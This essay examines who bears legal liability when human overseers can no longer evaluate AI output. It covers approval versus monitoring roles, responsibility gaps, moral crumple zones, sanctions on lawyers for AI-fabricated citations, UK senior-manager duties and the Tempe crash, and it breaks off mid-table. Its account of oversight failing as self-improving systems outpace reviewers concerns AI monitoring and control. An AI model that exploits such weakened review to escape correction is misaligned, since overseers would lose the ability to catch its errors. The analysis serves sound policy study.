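# The human in the loop as accountable party: legal liability for AI processes that overseers can no longer understand

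## What the human in the loop is for, and what it means to be liable

A human in the loop is a person whose approval or intervention is part of how an AI system's output takes effect. Examples include a doctor who accepts or rejects a diagnosis suggested by software and a loan officer who signs off an automated refusal of credit. Such people are common partly because the law requires them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies in the United States demand human involvement or oversight in algorithmic decisions. Other rules only encourage it. For instance, makers of software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid a costly regulatory process if they design the product to keep a doctor in the loop.

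A human in the loop may be there to catch errors, and may also be there so that someone is accountable for the errors nobody catches. An organisation has little reason to separate these purposes while its staff can judge the system's work, but the difference starts to matter when they no longer can.

### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Forms of human oversight of AI differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a "gate", because no output takes effect until the person acts. They call monitoring a "switch", because the system acts by default and the person can stop or change what it does. On an older scale of automation, a computer that carries out its suggestion if the human approves sits next to one that gives the human a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux point out that the step from approval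 to veto seems small but changes the person's causal role altogether, because doing nothing then allows the decision instead of blocking it.

A person can also set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what it does. Baum and Laux illustrate these roles with a single car. If the driver must confirm each lane change, she acts as a gate. The car chooses its own route unless she overrides it, so she acts as a switch for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to confirm or override, but she can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

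Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think that oversight has to rely more on setting limits when the work is done by AI agents, systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she gains nothing from having the agent. If she looks only at overall patterns, she can miss what she cares about, such as a student whose meetings the agent keeps declining. So she writes down purposes, boundaries and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspects the record and revises what she wrote. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. They think automation shifts the useful work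 from monitoring towards planning beforehand and learning afterwards. The supervisor must still judge what the AI system did when she inspects the record, and they concede that the scheme would fail if the record held a million justifications no human could read.

Writers disagree about how much a person must be able to do to count as a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues include anyone involved in a particular decision, effective or not. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to reduce risk substantially, which excludes a person who clicks "approve" without judgement, even if the process needs her approval to continue. The looser sense is more useful for liability, because a claimant can pursue the person who clicked whether or not she could judge what she was approving. In that sense, an overseer is anyone an organisation assigns to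 approve, monitor or stop an AI system.

### An engineer at a bank

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to maintain its lending software. The outside company that built the system is its developer (the "provider" in EU law), and the bank is its deployer. The system writes changes to the software, and an engineer at the bank reads each one and must approve it before it goes live. One change in 2,000 is harmful. For example, it might charge the wrong interest on a class of loans. Each harmful change she approves costs borrowers $100,000.

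Without review, the average cost would be $50 per change. At first she catches 80% of the harmful changes, which reduces the average cost to $10. The developer then improves the AI system several times, with the system doing more and more of the improving, and its changes become harder to follow. She now catches 10% of the harmful changes, and the average cost rises to $45. Over 10,000 changes, five of them harmful, borrowers lose an average of $100,000 in the early period and $450,000 in the later one. Her job title, her duties and her signature on each approval stay the same.

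The example assumes a fixed rate of harmful changes, but an improved system might write fewer of them. If only one change in 9,000 were harmful, borrowers would lose no more than they did at the start, even if the reviewer missed nine in ten of the harmful ones. So a reviewer can become less able to check the work while borrowers end up no worse off, or even safer, though it would be odd to credit her review for that.

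### Nine roles for the person in the loop

Correction and accountability are only two of the reasons for keeping a person involved. Crootof and colleagues list nine and do not claim the list is complete.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch factual errors, fit a general recommendation to a particular case, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a transfusion, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
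| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | An official explains why a prisoner did not get parole |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people whom the decision affects | A human judge takes part in sentencing, however accurate the software |
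| Accountability | Carry the liability or the censure | A doctor stays responsible for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about automation | A reviewer whose presence satisfies a rule, whatever she does |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve individual trades in a high-speed market |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A driver keeps a seat in an automated truck |
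| Interface | Help users deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

One person often fills several of these roles, and rulemakers rarely specify which they have in mind, even though the roles have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must have the power to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it but does not need the power to alter it.

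The corrective role also requires the overseer to be able to tell a good output from a bad one in the time she has. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a safety layer and rank what it can achieve, from taking over control, through detecting errors, to a partnership that performs better than human or machine alone. Such a partnership requires the overseer to intervene when the system is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS, which flagged people for fraud, charged them, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% of the alleged frauds were still mistaken. That is a poor result for a safeguard, and even the improvement may partly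 reflect other differences between the two sets of cases.

The accountability role addresses a different worry, that people will hand hard decisions to algorithms to escape responsibility for the outcome. A rule that places a person in the loop gives the injured party someone to sue, the regulator someone to question and the public someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues also describe less creditable motives. Powerful actors may want a human in the loop because they can influence that person, and an organisation or developer may want a scapegoat.

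Crootof and colleagues think the person in this role "might legitimately be held responsible" if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But nothing stops an organisation from filling the role with someone who has none of these. They use the term "liability sponge", coined by M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, for a person who takes the damages, professional sanctions or disgrace after something goes wrong. They suggest that "mere powerless presence" may be enough for that purpose. When this person also shields the system and the people behind it from blame, Elish's term is a "moral crumple zone". Crootof and colleagues add that American judges regularly attribute liability for robot accidents to the human in the loop rather than to the remote decision-makers who designed or bought the machine.

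The accountability role requires no skill at the task, so an organisation can give it to anyone it can identify. Whether doing so is fair or makes anyone safer is a separate question, and defenders of the role usually have in mind someone who can also do the task.

### The forms of liability

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. Liability is the part of that duty that the law enforces, and several forms of it can apply to the same event.

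A person is liable in negligence when she owes others a duty of care, fails to take the care that a reasonable person in her position would take, and so causes them harm. A borrower who sued the bank's engineer would have to show, among other things, that a competent reviewer would have caught the faulty change or refused to approve what she could not assess. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove the harm and its cause, but does not have to show that the defendant was careless. The law has long applied strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as blasting.

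Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm that a defective product causes, often without proof of carelessness. The EU has revised its product liability directive, and member states must bring the new version into national law by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the new directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial loss, so the bank's borrowers would need another legal basis for a claim.

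An employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. Claimants usually prefer to sue the employer, because a bank can pay $100,000 more easily than an engineer can. A regulator or licensing body can also reprimand, suspend or exclude a practitioner without waiting for anyone to sue. These professional sanctions matter a great deal to doctors and lawyers, but much less to the many software engineers who hold no licence.

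Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute someone and punish them with a fine or prison. Serious offences usually require intention, recklessness or gross carelessness. A human in the loop can face criminal charges. Crootof and colleagues recount that the US Navy charged the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain with homicide after the ship collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died. The ship's navigation display had shown which station controlled the steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one.

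Liability for negligence and most crimes depends on what the person did and what she could have known. Under strict liability, or an employer's liability for its employees, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. Much of the disagreement about AI and liability is about which of these rules should apply, and to whom.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

The complaint that overseers no longer understand an AI system can mean that they cannot judge whether an output is good, that they cannot explain how the system arrived at it, or that they cannot predict what the system will do in new cases.

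Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. The bank's engineer can work out by hand what interest a proposed change would charge, see that the sum is wrong and reject the change without knowing why the AI system wrote it. A researcher who studies the inside of neural networks might trace how the system produced the change but know too little about lending to say whether it is right. The bank's risk department may know from past records that one change in 2,000 is harmful but be unable to tell which.

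Evaluative ability is the ability to judge, and an overseer can keep it after losing the other two. Matthias (2004) observed in *The responsibility gap* that a tester can feed test patterns to a neural network and watch the results but cannot read off what the network has stored. Researchers have since learned to read some of it. He also noted that we cannot look into each other's heads either, which is why we set examinations. People may therefore still be able to check an opaque system's work.

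The opposite case is more troubling. In *The relationship between advanced AI systems and humans in 2075*, Perrault imagines a doctor using a diagnostic system far more capable than today's. The diagnosis looks strange to her, but she certifies it because she has seen convincing evidence that the system does better alone than in partnership with any doctor. She can predict that the system will usually be right, but not judge whether it is right about this patient. Perrault calls her a "responsibility sponge" and regards her responsibility as a formality.

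Legislation tends not to separate these abilities. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Knowing a system's limits is mostly prediction, while knowing when to override it requires judgement about the particular case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes Article 14 as a "capability standard" and adds that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. It is easy to confirm that an engineer is present but hard to measure what share of errors she catches.

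### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have traditionally held that a person is responsible only if she had control over what happened and knew what she was doing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) takes both conditions from Aristotle and connects the knowledge condition with demands that AI systems be transparent. But a reviewer mainly needs to know whether a given output is harmful, and she can sometimes know that without an explanation of how the system works.

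Matthias argued that when a machine learns, there may be no one who meets either condition. In his first example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to be blamed, and society absorbs the loss. In the second example, the vehicle steers itself and stores images of the terrain it has crossed, along with how hard each stretch was to cross. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that led there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars, which no one could have programmed in advance. Matthias called such cases, in which nobody has enough control to take responsibility, the responsibility gap.

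In a footnote, Matthias rejected the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer. People build such a system for places where no expert is available, he wrote, and if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. He thought supervision was impossible wherever the machine has better information than the operator or works too fast for her. That is too strong as a general claim, because even a partial check can be worth having. The engineer who catches 80% of harmful changes saves borrowers $40 on each change she reviews. His claim is much closer to the truth for the engineer who catches 10%.

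Matthias also treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concluded that a manufacturer who could not predict the machine's behavior could justly bear neither. But strict liability exists for harms that a careful defendant could not prevent, so victims can still be compensated when there is a responsibility gap. Some also reject the view that moral responsibility always requires fault. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who deploys an agent must answer for what it does, meaning that she owes reasons to those it harms, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand.

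### The argument in four steps

The problem of the liable overseer who cannot follow the work is an argument with four steps.

1. Human oversight serves both to correct an AI system and to provide someone who answers for it.
2. Correction requires evaluative ability, whereas a person can be made to answer without it.
3. Self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of changing themselves or building their successors, can take that ability away.
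4. The law may leave the liability where it was, on a person who now corrects very little.

The first two steps describe what oversight is for and are hard to dispute, although someone could argue that people who lack the ability to oversee a system can hardly be called accountable for it. The third is an empirical claim, and how far it holds depends on the evidence. AI systems might also produce work that is easier to check, or tools that help people check it.

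The word "may" in the fourth step matters because the engineer's reduced ability to assess changes could lead to different legal outcomes. A rule that requires her signature still applies when her catch rate falls from 80% to 10%, and the bank has no need to rewrite her duties, so she could take the blame for a change she could not assess. But a court that applied the ordinary standard of negligence might clear her because no competent engineer could have done better. The bank's liability for its staff might then fall away too, since it depends on a wrong by an employee. The borrowers would have to show that the bank had broken some duty of its own, for example under the loan contract, and if they could not, they could be left with a $100,000 loss for which nobody is liable.

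## The case for keeping a named person answerable

People who want a named human to be answerable for every AI system think some unfairness to that person is better than leaving victims with nobody to turn to. Their case doesn't depend on the person being able to do the system's work or check all of it. They argue that nobody can sue or punish a machine, that someone who must answer for a system has a reason to refuse a bad one, and that the people it harms are entitled to an answer. They add that large organisations tend to spread blame among so many people that nobody is held responsible, unless they decide beforehand who will be.

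### The IBM slide

A slide widely shared online carries the words "a computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. People usually credit it to a 1979 IBM training course, on thin evidence. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet by someone who had found the page among their father's work documents. A flood destroyed the page in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched for the original several times and found nothing, but that proves little because IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. An article on IBM's website has since attributed the line to a 1979 training manual, but the date and origin still rest on the poster's word. The slide may well be genuine, but it is not evidence that IBM ever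 had such a policy.

The reasoning on the slide also depends on an unstated assumption that whoever makes a decision must be the one who answers for it. Without that assumption, a computer's inability to answer for a decision does not rule out letting it decide. A bank could let an AI system decide and hold the manager who installed it accountable. Most defenders of keeping a named person answerable would accept that arrangement, which is much less restrictive than a ban on decisions by computers.

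They do rely on the slide's premise. A borrower cannot recover money from a system that owns nothing, and a regulator cannot strike it off. A contributor to a discussion on Andy Masley's blog objects that the whole purpose of accountability is to change bad behaviour, which training does to an AI system. This is a good point about correction, since a developer may be able to retrain a system after a faulty change more reliably than a bank can retrain an engineer. But retraining does not give the borrower her money back, and she cannot demand that it happen. If nobody has to answer to her, the developer alone decides whether the fault is worth fixing.

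### A reason to refuse, and somewhere for blame to stop

Suppose the AI system saves the bank $30 on each change it writes, but faults the engineer misses cost borrowers an average of $45 per change. The bank gains even though the system does more harm than good. If the prospect of liability affects what managers do, a manager who has put her name to the decision has a personal reason to care about the borrowers' losses. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) expect that people who can legitimately avoid blame will have less incentive to work for safety, pay attention or keep up their skills.

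This argument works only if the named person can say no. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, argues that legal duties should follow from the choice to delegate authority to a system. At many firms, those duties would fall on the manager who chose the system rather than the engineer who reviews its output.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the former bank analyst Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which an organisation makes decisions that nobody can be blamed for. One of his examples is the airline employee at the gate who tells a passenger that he cannot board. She did not make the rule and cannot change it, and whoever made it will never hear the passenger's complaint. Davies also recalls that in 1999 staff of the airline KLM put 440 squirrels through a shredder at Schiphol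 airport because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a policy whose writers had not anticipated a shipment of live squirrels. Davies argues that the damage occurs because the people who suffer from a decision are cut off from those who could change how the organisation makes it.

An AI system can easily become such a sink. The bank can blame the developer, the developer can reply that the bank approved the change, and the engineer can say that nobody could have spotted the fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that organisations had this "problem of many hands" long before AI, but they think AI makes it worse. They describe public agencies in which discretion has moved from officials who met citizens in person to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private contractors. When automated systems wrongly refused people welfare benefits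 in some American states, contractors could not or would not explain why.

Naming one person in advance is meant to prevent this. But if that person has no power over the system, she is in the same position as the employee at the gate, and the organisation has created another accountability sink by naming her.

### Answering when nobody is to blame

The obvious objection is that it is unjust to hold someone responsible for what she could neither know nor control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci show that this objection defeats only one kind of responsibility. They distinguish four, each of which can have its own gap:

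- Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people, who may ask without meaning to blame.
- Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify what they did to a forum that can question and judge them.
- Active responsibility looks ahead, and is the duty to see that a system serves people and does not harm them.

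Matthias's responsibility gap concerned culpability. The engineer who could not have seen the fault is not culpable for it, but she can still tell a borrower what the bank asked her to approve, how long she had, what she knew about how often she missed faults, and why she signed. Her manager can explain why the bank kept using the system. Both have a duty to find out whether the review still works before the next change goes live.

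Overseers who no longer understand a system do lose some of their ability to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on opaque diagnostic software and so cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient, which they count as a gap in moral accountability. She can explain why she trusted the software, but she cannot tell a patient why it found cancer.

It might also be acceptable for nobody to be culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this, and they think it could tolerate the same from AI if the risk were as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the dispute is about whether anyone can set standards of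 reasonable care for AI, as engineers have for bridges. The example also supports keeping a named person answerable, because a bridge collapse usually leads to an inquiry where the engineers have to explain themselves, even if it clears them.

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child despite having taken every reasonable precaution. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents may demand an answer and the driver must give one.

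Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's view that a reason for action does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who could not take his children to the beach as promised now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Likewise, the driver's duty to guard against collisions still requires things of him after a collision, including facing the family, explaining how he drove and acknowledging their claim on him. If he did not, he would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive, but offers it as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver. Other philosophers disagree, including David Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement and so thinks the driver is not answerable for the death.

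Kiener's view suits an overseer who cannot follow an AI system's work, because an answer need not be a technical explanation. "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough if it is true. If the engineer's approval puts a change into effect, she helps to cause the harm and has a duty to guard against it, so she meets both of his conditions. It is less clear that she helps to cause the harm if she only monitors a system that acts by itself.

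But his argument does not show that one named person should be liable. Kiener separates answerability from strict liability, since the driver can escape blame and any duty of redress by showing that he took due care. The engineer's duty to answer to the borrower is therefore no reason to fine her. The theory also gives no reason to choose her over others. Kiener thinks AI makes many people responsible, and in the case of a self-driving vehicle he considers the programmers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users. The reason to choose one of them in advance has to be practical, which is that the injured person may not know whom to ask when everyone is answerable.

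### Lawyers answer for everything they file

Courts already hold lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings, even when another person or an AI tool did the work, under a rule much older than the tools. In *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), a KIOS radio report, Carla Wale of the University of Washington School of Law explains that lawyers must read any case an AI tool gives them before citing it.

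The best-known American case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research and cited cases that did not exist. When the court ordered him to produce them, he asked ChatGPT for summaries and submitted those. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in them "gibberish" and held two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. One of the two, Peter LoDuca, had not done the research or read the cases. He had signed the filing because his colleague was not admitted to practise in that court.

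The leading English judgment is the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases. In one, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI to write her argument, and the court did not believe her account of where the cases came from. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court found grounds to start contempt proceedings but chose not to, partly because she was so junior and partly because those who trained and supervised her might also have failed. It referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators. A paralegal had sent the opposing side an email dismissing the problem, but the court found her blameless because she had followed her supervisor's instructions.

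In the other case, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fakes bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. The client took responsibility and tried to clear his solicitor. The court said that a client's mistakes do not absolve his lawyer, and referred the solicitor to his regulator as well. The judges compared relying on AI to relying on a trainee's work, which a lawyer must also check. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had.

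Large firms with elaborate procedures have made the same mistake. In April 2026 Andrew Dietderich, co-chair of the restructuring practice at the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in New York for AI-generated errors in an emergency motion. The firm told the judge that it had not followed its own protocols, as Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports. Its standard review had also missed the errors, according to Bar & Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*. Opposing lawyers found some of them. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) adds that the firm trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" before letting them use AI tools.

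Penalties vary widely. In May 2026 a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. After a clerk found fabricated quotations in his draft, the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). An Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial law society $31,150 in costs, the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to an expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). KIOS reports that a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record.

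The number of known cases has grown quickly. The researcher Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It listed more than 1,200 cases by early April 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, with 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases later that month. Charlotin's total includes people who represented themselves as well as lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI-generated research that someone had checked properly, so the totals do not measure how often lawyers skip the check.

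### Senior managers and "reasonable steps"

British financial regulation makes named people higher up the organisation answerable. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility for failures under their management by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The UK responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement records which parts of the business she is responsible for.

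Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so, and she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The regulator must prove all three. Parliament had originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement before it took effect.

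A case at the British bank TSB shows how the test works for technical matters. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. A supplier had built and run the platform with the help of many subcontractors, and no one expected Abarca to check their work himself. The regulator faulted him for not doing enough to make sure the supplier was ready and for accepting its assurances too easily.

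The head of technology at the lending bank could meet a similar standard without being able to read any of the AI system's changes. She could have someone plant known faults among them and count how many the engineer catches. She could test each change on copies of old loans before it goes live, or let the system make only changes that the bank can reverse. If she found that review caught 10% of the planted faults and kept treating the engineer's signature as a safeguard, she would struggle to justify that decision.

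### A check that was possible

*Unlimited Liability* (Michael Steep, 2026) uses lawyers who cited fabricated cases to illustrate a wider worry that professionals are taking on liability for AI errors "they may not be equipped to detect". The worry is reasonable, but lawyers are a poor example. They are very well equipped to detect a case that does not exist, and the courts punished them for skipping a check they could have made. The High Court pointed out that the trainee barrister could have searched the National Archives' free website or walked to a law library. The solicitor in the £89.4 million claim could have looked up all 45 citations, at five minutes each, in under four hours. Reading a real case and deciding whether it supports the argument takes longer, but lawyers train for years to do that.

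The engineer who now catches 10% of harmful changes, by contrast, has no archive in which to look up whether a change is sound. If she reads every change carefully and still misses 90% of the harmful ones because no reviewer could do better, the rule in *Ayinde* gives no reason to penalise her. It might give one if she had signed without reading, or had told the bank that she could vouch for changes she did not understand.

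Legal work may move closer to her position. Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS that he is wary of "agentic" products that offer to do a legal job from start to finish. He expects even conscientious lawyers to miss things once these products hide the intermediate steps. A lawyer would still find it easy to look up the citations, but might not notice that the system had discarded the one document that mattered.

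The Senior Managers Regime is the better model for work that nobody can check piece by piece, because it requires a manager to justify how she ran an activity and does not assume that she inspected every result. It still depends on fault, so a manager who took all reasonable steps faces no penalty, though the regulator can make her explain what she did and the firm may still be liable. It also depends on her having some evidence to examine. She can test with planted faults, but only of kinds that someone already knows how to recognise, and a good score may mean little if the improved system makes different kinds of mistakes. If she has no other evidence that the system is safe, the only reasonable step may be to refuse to use it.

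## The case that the overseer becomes a scapegoat

The courts that punished lawyers for fake citations and the regulator that fined TSB's chief information officer could each name a step that the person should have taken and was able to take. Critics of human oversight worry about the overseer for whom nobody can name such a step. She is closest to the machine when it fails, and she takes the blame for a failure that other people built into it.

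### How blame moves to the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human operator of a highly automated system similarly protects the technology, because the operator gets the blame when something goes wrong. She studied two famous accidents and the press coverage that followed.

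The first was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the operators had not designed the control room.

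The second was the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. By then the nose was so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. CNN's report led with the pilots' "loss of cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

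Elish traces part of this pattern to how regulators certify autopilots. Under American standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. People are bad at taking over suddenly because their skills and attention decline while the machine flies, but certification does not cover the handover. If the software met its standard, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A federal rule also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and that rule stayed the same for decades while computers took over most of the flying.

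The technology's reputation also shapes how people explain an accident. In 1986 an aviation expert told a newspaper that the computers on a new Airbus would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Anyone who believes that will look for a pilot's mistake after a crash. Early news stories about the Three Mile Island accident relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. The managers and the regulator had reasons to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the plant's design.

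Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the story became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects operators to be blamed mainly when an accident becomes public immediately and they had some visible part in it.

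Her evidence is about public perceptions, and she leaves legal liability aside. She also chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often it applies. She accepts that the Air France pilots had enough time and information to save the plane. Her cases do show that a true statement about an operator's mistake can stop people from asking about other people's mistakes.

### Rules that make a bad system look safe

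Legislators now create posts like these on purpose. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. Drawing on experiments with people who check algorithms' advice, Green argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. Green also argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because a promise of human review reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

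The bank's lending software shows how the second objection could work. The AI system saves the bank $30 on each change it writes, but without review each change would cost borrowers an average of $50. If a regulator believes that the engineer still catches 80% of harmful changes, it will estimate the average cost to borrowers at $10 per change and see no reason to object. She now catches 10%, so the real cost is $45. Her review saves borrowers $5 per change, but it does more harm than good if the regulator would have stopped the system had it known how little she catches.

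Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. That has not become the usual practice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American plans for AI in government, including the White House's policy framework. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) goes further than Green and opposes human oversight itself. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help them most.

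An organisation can even gain legally by adding a person who does nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that certain rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a nominal reviewer may be enough to remove those rights. The UK's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers and academics rarely explain how to achieve this. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without saying what that person can do.

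Wilson and colleagues blame the word "loop" for some of the confusion. In the control loops that engineers drew for remotely operated machines, information travels from the sensors to a person, and her instructions travel back. But keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means telling her what is going on. An organisation can use the phrase to suggest control when its reviewer merely receives information. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

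In *Who's responsible when AI makes mistakes?*, a University of Virginia interview from April 2026, the philosopher David Danks describes a radiologist who must sign off on every AI diagnosis but gets no time to second-guess it. Requiring her signature settles who is accountable, he says, "but only by making humans the perpetual scapegoats". Danks sees signs that medicine and other fields are heading this way.

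His radiologist could do the job if the hospital gave her more time, though that would reduce the savings it hoped for. An extra hour may not help the bank's engineer, who cannot follow the change in front of her. It may not help the doctor Perrault imagines either, who certifies a diagnosis that looks strange to her.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over if the car failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

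| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
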